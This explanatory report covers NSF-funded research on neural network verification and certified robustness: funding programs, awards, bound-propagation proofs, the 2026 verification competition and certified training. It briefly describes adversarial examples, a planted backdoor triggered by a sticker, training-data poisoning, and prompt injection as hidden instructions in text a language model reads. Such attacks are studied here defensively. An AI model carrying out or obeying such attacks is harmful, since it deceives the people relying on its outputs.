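# Research on neural network verification and certified robustness funded by the NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program

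## The NSF programs, their awards, and what a robustness guarantee is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have applied it mostly to robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A network has certified robustness when researchers have proved this. Since the late 2010s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded some of this work through two programs. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is its main program for research on security and privacy. Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) paired specialists in formal methods, who use logic and mathematics to prove things about computer systems, with researchers from another area of computing.

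The work responds to a weakness known as the adversarial example. Suppose a network correctly labels a small photograph of a stop sign. An attacker then brightens some pixels and darkens others, each by too little for a person to notice, in a pattern that changes the network's answer to "speed limit". NSF's announcement of its 2018 security grants, published by R&D World as *NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* (2018), warned that image recognition systems "can be easily deceived".

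Testing cannot rule such examples out, because there are too many candidates. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each number by at most 1, nearly every number has three possible values, and the image has about 3 to the power 3,072 neighbors, a figure with more than 1,400 digits. Testers do much better than chance when they use the network's gradients to search for a wrong answer, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, and someone else may design a better search. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a large SaTC project, listed this problem as "Adaptive adversaries sidestep defenses" on a slide of open challenges.

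### Local robustness and what it takes to prove it

A proof covers all the neighbors at once. Write fᵢ(x) for the score that the network gives label i on input x, and F(x) for the label with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

Two ways of measuring the distance are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². If the pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 numbers of the small image by one step gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an ℓ2 distance of about 0.217. Changing only one number, by 0.2, gives a distance of 0.2 under both measures, which is within an ℓ2 limit of 0.217 but about fifty times an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. Interpreting a certificate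 therefore requires knowing both which distance it uses and its ε.

Local robustness is one kind of specification, a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what the network's output must satisfy on all of them. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it. The verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the specification or finds a violation.

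A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. Let c be the network's label at x, and call the gap between f_c(x′) and the highest score of any other label the margin. The network is robust at x if the margin stays above zero across the whole neighborhood. Say its smallest value there is really 0.4. A quick calculation may guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.2, which is true and settles nothing. A program that stops at this point and reports "unknown" is sound but incomplete. If it refines the calculation until it can guarantee at least 0.1, it has a proof. (A program that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly sound as well.)

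Researchers usually report results over a test set as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at a stated distance. Both conditions matter because a network that gives every image the same label is robust on every input but has no practical use. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and of those, the verifier proves 600 robust, an attack breaks 250, and 50 remain undecided. Certified accuracy is 60 percent. The true share of correct and robust answers is between 60 and 65 percent, and a better verifier could narrow that range without any change to the network. With randomized smoothing, a method that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

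A robustness guarantee also covers only the changes its specification describes. *Seeking a New Element in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from New York University's Tandon engineering school, described how the school's researchers made a network read the stop sign outside their office as a speed-limit sign by sticking a Post-It note on it. The note triggered a backdoor, a hidden response that someone had already planted in the software, though the case looks like an adversarial example. A Post-It also changes a few pixels by a lot, so a proof about tiny changes to every pixel would not have covered it. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues observed that earlier verification work had mainly checked local robustness, and they instead took up the verification of poisoning, the corruption of a network through its training data.

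### What SaTC and FMitF pay for

SaTC is the much larger program. Its 2018 portfolio came to $78.2 million for more than 225 new projects in 32 states, according to the announcement in R&D World. The money funded machine learning as well as cryptography, network security, privacy and usability, so the total does not measure spending on verification.

FMitF was smaller and had stricter rules about who could apply. In 2018 NSF limited the fields that formal methods researchers could partner with to five, including machine learning. By the program's last call for proposals, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, NSF had opened it to any area of computing that could benefit. Each research proposal needed at least one lead investigator or co-investigator with expertise in formal methods, at least one from the partner field, and a written plan for their collaboration. NSF expected to spend $10.5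 million a year on about 18 awards. About nine would be research awards of up to $1 million over four years, a limit NSF had just raised from $750,000. The rest would fund work to turn research prototypes into usable tools (up to $150,000 each) and to develop teaching materials (up to $250,000).

On paper, the programs differ in how they treat malicious threats. NSF excluded work on "specific vulnerabilities or attacks" from FMitF and accepted security only as part of a wider effort at correctness and reliability. In SaTC's current call, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, NSF requires applicants to describe the risk, malicious intent or threat they address, and encourages those whose work on reliability involves no malicious threat to try other programs, including FMitF.

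A robustness proof fits either description. The formula to prove is the same whether an attacker or dirt on a lens alters the pixels, but the first case is security research and the second is reliability research. *2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* (Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli, 2025) reports that some participants at FMitF's November 2024 meeting asked how the program differed from SaTC. Groups working on AI named scale and the difficulty of formally specifying desired properties as obstacles, and one group proposed analyzing what a system is most likely to do instead of everything it could do. Others worried about who would pay to maintain tools over many years, and one group asked "How to fund the next Dafny?", referring to a programming language with a built-in verifier.

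### Where the programs stand in late 2026

SaTC is open under a new name, Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace. NSF has archived the older call, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, which had added the security of generative AI to its topics, and NSF's page titled *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* directs applicants to the new one. NSF plans to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards under the new call, with research projects capped at $1.2 million. The call lists formal methods under foundations and attacks on AI systems under cybersecurity and AI, so a proposal on verified robustness could fit under either topic. NSF has paused education proposals but describes the program as active. The closing date is January 25, 2027, according to the notice on the federal grants site (NSF, 2024), last updated on October 5, 2026.

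FMitF is closed. NSF has archived both the call for proposals and the program's page, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, and names no successor on either. The call set a deadline of February 17, 2026, but HigherGov's *Formal Methods in the Field*, a commercial copy of the federal grants notice, lists an archive date of June 7, 2025, so the 2026 round probably never took place.

The nearest substitute for FMitF is NSF's general call for computing research, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025). It replaced three earlier calls, but not FMitF's, and one of its eleven programs, Software and Hardware Foundations, supports research on the verification of software and hardware. Awards are capped at $1 million over four years, as in FMitF. The total budget is far larger, at up to $280 million a year, but verification projects must compete for it with the rest of computer science. Researchers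 who want to prove properties of neural networks can still apply, but no money is reserved for formal methods, and NSF no longer requires a collaboration plan or makes verification specialists find a partner. SaTC's December 2024 call still directs applicants to FMitF.

### The awards

The most prominent grant in SaTC's 2018 portfolio created the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Patrick McDaniel at Penn State. Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018) gives the total as $9.98 million, about an eighth of the portfolio, which NSF rounded to $10 million. UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* names the other investigators as Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at UC San Diego, Somesh Jha at Wisconsin, Dawn Song at Berkeley, and the Virginia group itself. Penn State's *SaTC* project record lists the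 university's own share as $4,971,520, while the grants database Grantome lists $2,954,421 under fiscal year 2018. The lower figure is probably a first installment.

Proof was a modest part of the center's plans. Its abstract, which Penn State reproduces, describes three research directions. The first concerns attacks on a finished model. The center promised "formally grounded measurements of robustness against adversarial examples" and a study of the resources attacks require and where they fail. Verification fits best in this direction, although a rigorous measurement need not be a proof. The second direction deals with corrupted training data and combines measures of robustness with new training methods. The third covers the abuse of generative models and the theft of models, and the abstract mentions no guarantees for it. McDaniel did speak in 2018 of learning algorithms with "rigorous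 and meaningful guarantees", and the center's slide lists the lack of strong provable guarantees as one of five challenges. But most of the agenda was attacks, measurement and other kinds of defenses, and the abstract doesn't show how much of the $10 million went to proofs.

Other SaTC awards from that year have a similar mix. A team led from Columbia University, with New York University as partner, proposed to test, verify and debug neural networks. The team's *SaTC* project page on CPS-VO, a website for NSF-funded research groups, describes the four tools they planned. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which a network misbehaves. BadNets produces networks with known hidden faults, so the team could check whether DeepXplore finds them. VisualBackProp helps a person debug a network by eye. SafetyNets, which is for "verifiable execution" in the cloud, lets a customer check that a remote computer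 ran the intended network, but a faithfully executed network may still be fooled by a few altered pixels. MIT held a smaller award, titled "Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning" in CPS-VO's *SaTC* listing. Hao Chen and Neil Zhenqiang Gong presented their award, "Towards Robust Machine Learning Systems", at SaTC's 2022 investigators' meeting, whose materials are also on CPS-VO.

Each FMitF award aims for proof from the start and focuses on a particular field of application. In *FMitF*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) reported the first formal verification of networks that segment medical images, marking out structures such as a multiple sclerosis lesion in a three-dimensional brain scan. The network labels every point of the scan, so the team first had to define robustness for this kind of output. Xu and Wang (2024) work on networks for electric power systems. They use α,β-CROWN,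 a verifier that runs on graphics processors, and add the physical laws of the grid to the specification. They are also developing training methods that make networks easier to certify.

Tevfik Bultan and Yufei Ding's award funds research on both whether a network misclassifies any input within distance ε of a given input and what proportion of those nearby inputs it misclassifies. Two networks that both fail the yes-or-no test can differ enormously in that proportion. In its announcement, *Bultan and Ding*, UC Santa Barbara put the grant at $750,000 over four years but did not name the program. The amount equals FMitF's old ceiling for research awards, which suggests but does not establish that FMitF funded it.

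CAREER awards, NSF's grants for faculty early in their careers, need the same caution. Gagandeep Singh received one in February 2023 for work on reusing proofs from one verification problem in another (University of Illinois, *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable*). ThanhVu Nguyen won one the same month, on his third attempt, for what was then a new line of research for him, and later published the application with comments as *ThanhVu Nguyen's Annotated NSF CAREER'23 Proposal*. Both awards are plainly about verification, but NSF makes CAREER awards through many programs, so their subject doesn't show which program funded them. Huan Zhang's award, which began in August 2026, is for extending bound propagation, a neural network verification technique that computes limits on a network's values layer by layer, to general-purpose solvers for mathematical constraints.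 The program codes in NSF's *CAREER* record are for artificial intelligence, early-career faculty and programming languages, not SaTC or FMitF. Cheng Tan of Northeastern University, who builds verified networks for computer systems, attended the 2024 FMitF meeting as an "aspiring" investigator (slide by Tan, 2024), so the money for that work presumably came from elsewhere.

SaTC has meanwhile moved on to language models. Gong's newer award, listed in Duke University's *Collaborative Research* record, runs from October 2025 to September 2029 and concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read as data, such as a web page. The partner abstract, in Penn State's *Collaborative Research* entry, describes plans for a systematic study of the threat and new defenses against it. The aim is still security in SaTC's usual sense, but the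 definition of local robustness is hard to apply here because a hidden instruction can have any length or content, and no obvious ε separates it from harmless text.

In the table, a dash stands for a missing number, date or sum.

| Award | Program | Investigators | Dates | Amount | Aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1805310 and partner awards | SaTC | McDaniel (Penn State), with five other universities | Oct 2018 – Oct 2023 | About $10 million; $4,971,520 of it to Penn State | Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | R&D World; Penn State |
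| — | SaTC | Columbia, with NYU | Aug 2018 – Jul 2021 | — | Tools to test, debug and safely run networks | CPS-VO |
| — | SaTC | MIT | Aug 2018 – Jul 2021 | — | Adversarially robust machine learning | CPS-VO |
| 1801751 | SaTC | Chen, Gong | — | — | Robust machine learning systems | CPS-VO |
| — | SaTC | Gong (Duke), with Penn State | Oct 2025 – Sep 2029 | — | Defenses against prompt injection | Duke University |
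| 2220401 | FMitF | Johnson, Oguz, Ma (Vanderbilt) | — | — | Verification for medical imaging | Johnson and colleagues |
| 2319242, 2319243 | FMitF | Xu (Drexel), Wang (Illinois Institute of Technology) | — | — | Verified networks for power systems | Xu and Wang |
| 2124039 | Unconfirmed | Bultan, Ding (UC Santa Barbara) | Four years | $750,000 | Scalable and quantitative verification | UC Santa Barbara |
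| CAREER | Unconfirmed | Singh (Illinois) | Awarded Feb 2023 | — | Sharing and transfer of proofs | University of Illinois |
| CAREER | Unconfirmed | Nguyen | Awarded Feb 2023 | — | Neural network verification | Nguyen |
| 2543005 (CAREER) | Neither | Zhang (Illinois) | Aug 2026 – Jul 2031 | $597,023 | Bound propagation for general solvers | NSF |

Most papers in this field acknowledge several funders, and authors rarely explain which grant paid for which result. The labels "SaTC-funded" and "FMitF-funded" therefore apply below only where a paper's acknowledgement or an NSF record names the award and the award's program is certain. Work under the unconfirmed awards is labeled only "NSF-funded," as is work under Jha's award 1836978 and the CAREER award of Bo Li, another researcher on certified robustness. Even a confirmed label means only that the program contributed, since other funders may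 have paid for more.

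## Verifying a trained network with bounds and case splitting

A trained neural network is a long formula built from simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, it then applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The bend at zero makes verification hard. Without it, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, whose smallest value over a range of inputs is easy to find. With n ReLUs, each either on or off, there may be up to 2ⁿ linear formulas, each valid for different inputs.

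A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers cope:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25.

The specification is that f(x) is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Here f stands for the margin between the right label and its closest rival, and the range covers all inputs within ε = 1 of the input 0. A plot shows that f stays at 0.25 until x = 0, rises to 0.75 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.25 at x = 1, so its minimum is 0.25 and the specification holds. Nobody can plot a function of 3,072 pixel values, so a verifier has to check the specification by calculating bounds.

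### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The crudest form of bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination is 0 from the first unit and 0.5 from the second:

f(x) ≥ 0 − 2·0.5 + 0.25 = −0.75.

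This is true but doesn't prove anything. The worst combination never occurs, because the second unit outputs 0.5 only at x = 1, where the first outputs 1. Interval bounds don't account for this connection between the two units.

Linear bounds keep it. CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

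αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A unit whose input never changes sign needs no approximation. In the example, the first ReLU has a plus sign, so a lower bound on f needs the line below it, αx. The second has a minus sign and needs the line above it, which works out to 0.25x + 0.25. Substituting both gives

f(x) ≥ αx − 2(0.25x + 0.25) + 0.25 = (α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

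Over the whole range, the right-hand side is at least −|α − 0.5| − 0.25. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.75, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting α to 0.5 cancels the x terms and raises the bound to −0.25.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution from the output back to the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that this takes about as much computation as the backward pass that computes gradients in training. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for the best slopes. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound even if the search stops early.

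However, no slope raises the example's bound above −0.25. A linear programming solver, which finds the exact optimum of a problem with linear constraints, would also get −0.25 from the same lines.

### Split constraints and branch and bound

The next step is to consider two cases. The first ReLU outputs x if x ≥ 0 and zero if x ≤ 0, so neither case needs an approximation for that unit.

In this tiny network, the split just cuts the input range in half. In a deep network, a unit's input depends on all the pixels in a complicated way, so its sign doesn't give a range for each pixel. Ordinary bound propagation can't use such a condition. In the case x ≥ 0, for example, the lines above give f(x) ≥ 0.5x − 0.25, but minimizing this over the full range from −1 to 1 gives −0.75 again, at x = −1, which the case excludes.

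Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this in 2021 with an extra multiplier, β, for each split. Since x isn't negative in this case, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound remains valid:

f(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x − 0.25.

Setting β = 0.5 raises the minimum from −0.75 to −0.25. That is still not enough, because the line above the second ReLU dates from before the split. The same device can tighten the limits on that unit's input. With a multiplier of 1, the bound x − 0.5 ≥ (1 − 1)x − 0.5 shows that the input can't fall below −0.5, where the old limit was −1.5. The line above the second ReLU becomes 0.5x, and

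f(x) ≥ x − 2(0.5x) + 0.25 = 0.25.

In the other case, x ≤ 0 and the second unit's input is at most −0.5, so both ReLUs output zero and f is exactly 0.25. The two cases cover the whole range, so the proof is complete, and its bound equals the true minimum.

In branch and bound, the verifier repeats this procedure as long as necessary, bounding each case, dropping it if the bound is positive, and otherwise splitting it again. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on these methods, follows a common order described by Li and colleagues. It first attacks the network to find a counterexample, since finding one ends the job. It then tries a single round of bounds, and starts splitting only if both attempts fail. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input range itself. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side, which in the example means cutting at x = 0. For images, which have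 thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on ReLUs.

Once the verifier has split every ReLU that could be either active or inactive, each remaining case is linear, and the optimized bound is exact. Some cases are impossible. If a verifier also split the second unit, for example, one case would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. Suitable multipliers can then raise the lower bound without limit, so the verifier can detect the contradiction and discard the case. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that their method is complete as well as sound.

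Bound propagation is faster in practice than linear programming because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which lets a graphics processor handle thousands of cases at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run that way. On three image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per specification, β-CROWN averaged 118, 78 and 6 seconds, while an older branch-and-bound verifier that relied on linear programming averaged 2,368, 2,871 and 2,751. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, because the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

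Better bounds also let researchers prove more about a trained network. For one classifier of handwritten digits, plain CROWN proved only 1.0 percent of 200 test images robust at ε = 0.3. β-CROWN proved 70.5 percent, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5 percent.

### The tools and their funding

Shiqi Wang and colleagues at Columbia built two earlier verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, in 2018. ReluVal tracks formulas in the input variables instead of plain intervals, and splits the input range. Neurify adds straight-line approximations and splits on ReLUs, but uses a linear programming solver on the resulting cases.

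Wang and colleagues acknowledge several NSF awards for β-CROWN, along with Air Force, Army and company funding. They identify the CAREER awards but list the other NSF awards only by number. One of these, CNS-1801426, is probably a SaTC award, since its number is close to those of known SaTC awards from 2018 and Columbia led a SaTC project that started that year. This is unconfirmed, so β-CROWN is counted here only as NSF-funded. Zhang's group at Illinois acknowledges Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and another NSF award for its recent work on α,β-CROWN. That award's program is also unconfirmed.

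Three other American verifiers take somewhat different routes:

- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, the tool records it and avoids every later case that contains the same combination.
- NNV, from Vanderbilt, passes whole sets of possible values through the network. It describes them as star sets, geometric shapes defined by linear constraints. In exact mode it would cut the example's range at 0 and 0.5 and carry three pieces forward.
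- nnenum, from Stony Brook, also uses star sets, but starts with rough approximations and refines them only where it must.

The field's annual competition has the clearest link to FMitF. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges award 2220401, the FMitF grant for medical imaging led by Taylor Johnson, who is also on the NNV team. The report is therefore FMitF-funded, but the acknowledgement doesn't show who funded each tool, because it covers all the organizers together and also lists other NSF awards, the Air Force and the defense research agency DARPA. The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing.

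### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organizers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, using standard file formats for networks and specifications. Each instance combines a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks the year before.

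A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. The table's last column also counts claimed violations for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample.

| Tool | Team | Score | Instances solved | Of these, proved | Incorrect |
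|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Illinois and partners | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | TU Munich | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | Kent | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
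| n2v | Vanderbilt | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | Unaffiliated | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances in a benchmark on classifying sentences, but the penalty for 86 incorrect results there wiped out its score. If all 94 of its incorrect results had been "unknown" instead, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported that NeuralSAT finished second in 2025. Agate's 955 errors came from a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it submitted.

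Results from SuperSimple, a baseline verifier without case splitting, show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple attacks the network, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the instance. It solved 46 percent of the instances, mostly by finding counterexamples, and proved 544 specifications, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN's overall rate of 94 percent is easy to misread. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, so the people who build the tools also choose which problems count. Some of those problems are nearly trivial for current methods: SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a benchmark on detecting malware. On a new benchmark of networks trained for certified robustness, α,β-CROWN managed 38 of 60. The 94 percent describes a set of problems that developers were willing to be scored on, and isn't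 an estimate of how many networks in use anyone could verify.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. They describe the tool as "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the code from their instructions. It combines known techniques, including linear bounds with optimized slopes, star sets and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck had no incorrect results and solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, which comes from the same group, though nnenum ran without a graphics processor. The AI could draw on years of published methods and public benchmarks, so the result is better evidence that AI can build a strong verifier from existing ideas than that it can invent a new approach.

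### What a proof leaves open

A tool can finish the competition without penalties and still be unsound. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a counterexample that could trigger a penalty, so ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN's score for the benchmark fell to 61.5. ACT may have been right, but the competition results can't confirm it.

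SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a specification as proved if the range of sampled outputs contains no violation. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool received credit for 204 of them and scored a perfect 100 on two benchmarks.

Two benchmarks test for bugs more directly. One consists of logic puzzles rewritten as neural networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the organizers know every answer. SuperSimple got 14 of these wrong, and CORA got one wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN made its only error on it. The tool solved 59 of the 60 instances, but the penalty for that error put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53.

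The proof for f also ignores rounding. It treats x as an exact real number, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and even the order of operations can matter. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Such errors are too small to threaten a margin of 0.25 in a network with two ReLUs, but in a large network with a margin close to zero, the formula may satisfy a specification that the running program violates. The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for this on ordinary processors, but they do not guarantee it on graphics processors, and in 2026 they entered PyRAT on a machine that had one.

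Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a specification while another "violated" it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the organizers required every submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output clearly violated the specification, the tool got its points and any rival that had reported a proof was penalized. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its rivals were not penalized. In the example, an input with f(x) = 0.00005 would fall into this second group. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since a borderline case could still give a different result in another environment.

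A more thorough remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula, with tools that analyze the arithmetic the computer will actually perform. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 912 problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on it.

For bugs in the verifier, the most promising answer is to make it show its work. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but "proved" normally arrives as a bare word. A verifier could supply a certificate with it. In the case x ≥ 0 of the example, let q be the output of the second ReLU. A counterexample would need

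x − 2q + 0.25 ≤ 0,

while the line above the second ReLU gives q ≤ 0.5x, or 2q − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is impossible. A result known as Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them exposes the contradiction in this way. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the lines are valid and that the cases cover every input, and it can still be far smaller than the verifier.

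Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, another verifier, so that users don't have to rely on Marabou's own code. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition's organizers have a longer-term goal of requiring certificates for every "proved" answer.

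## Training for certified robustness and certifying with random noise

Even the best verifiers fail on networks that were not trained to be verifiable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five image classifiers with adversarial training, the standard practical defense, in which a network learns to correctly label training images that an attack has altered. One network, trained on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, labeled 88.67 percent of test images correctly, and 72.41 percent stayed correct under strong attacks at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. The other four networks did no better. Ten images is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between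 72 percent and roughly zero.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at particular points but does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds narrow. The slack from each approximated ReLU grows in later layers, and removing it by branch and bound can take too many splits for all but small networks. Li, Xie and Li explain in *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, that no fast verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe distance unless P = NP.

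### Training on the bounds

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training minimizes a loss that is high when the margin m between the right label and its rival is low. With two labels, the usual choice is

L(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Certified training replaces m with the lowest margin that the bounds allow anywhere in the neighborhood. The true worst-case loss then lies between two quantities that a computer can calculate:

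loss at the worst point an attack finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss at the bound.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25, has a true minimum margin of 0.25, so its worst-case loss is 0.58. Interval arithmetic guarantees a margin of only −0.75, for a loss of 1.14. Training can shrink this gap by adjusting the weights. If the coefficient 2 is replaced with a weight w, the interval bound is 0.25 − 0.5w. Reducing w to 0.4 raises the bound to 0.05, which is positive, so interval arithmetic alone proves the specification.

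The new network computes a different function, though. The old f rose to 0.75 and then fell to 0.25 at x = 1, while the new one keeps rising to 1.05. If the data required that fall, the new network is easier to verify but less accurate.

### Why loose bounds train better

In practice, training with linear bounds produces worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter and so should give a better training signal. Melis and colleagues point to two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly. Plain CROWN, for instance, sets the slope of the line below a ReLU to 0 or 1 depending on which side of zero the input range extends further. A tiny change in a weight can flip that choice and make the bound jump, which is bad for a training method that improves weights in small steps. Interval bounds change more smoothly.

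The other explanation is that interval training tightens the intervals, as the change to w did, while training on other bounds does not. How loose the intervals are at the start matters less if training then tightens them.

Pure interval training still restricts the network too much, so recent methods mix in attacks. The loss in MTL-IBP, one of the strongest, is

α·(loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α)·(loss at the attacked point).

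This α is a weight, unrelated to the slopes in CROWN. It can be very small. In a closely related method, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. As they lowered α, standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images labeled correctly) rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. This doesn't affect the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

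### What certified training costs

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Images and ℓ∞ distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
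|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Certified training lowers standard accuracy, especially at the larger distance. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with adversarial training and with certified training. The certified network's standard accuracy was 9.46 percentage points lower at 2/255 and 19.86 points lower at 8/255, where it labeled only 53.69 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

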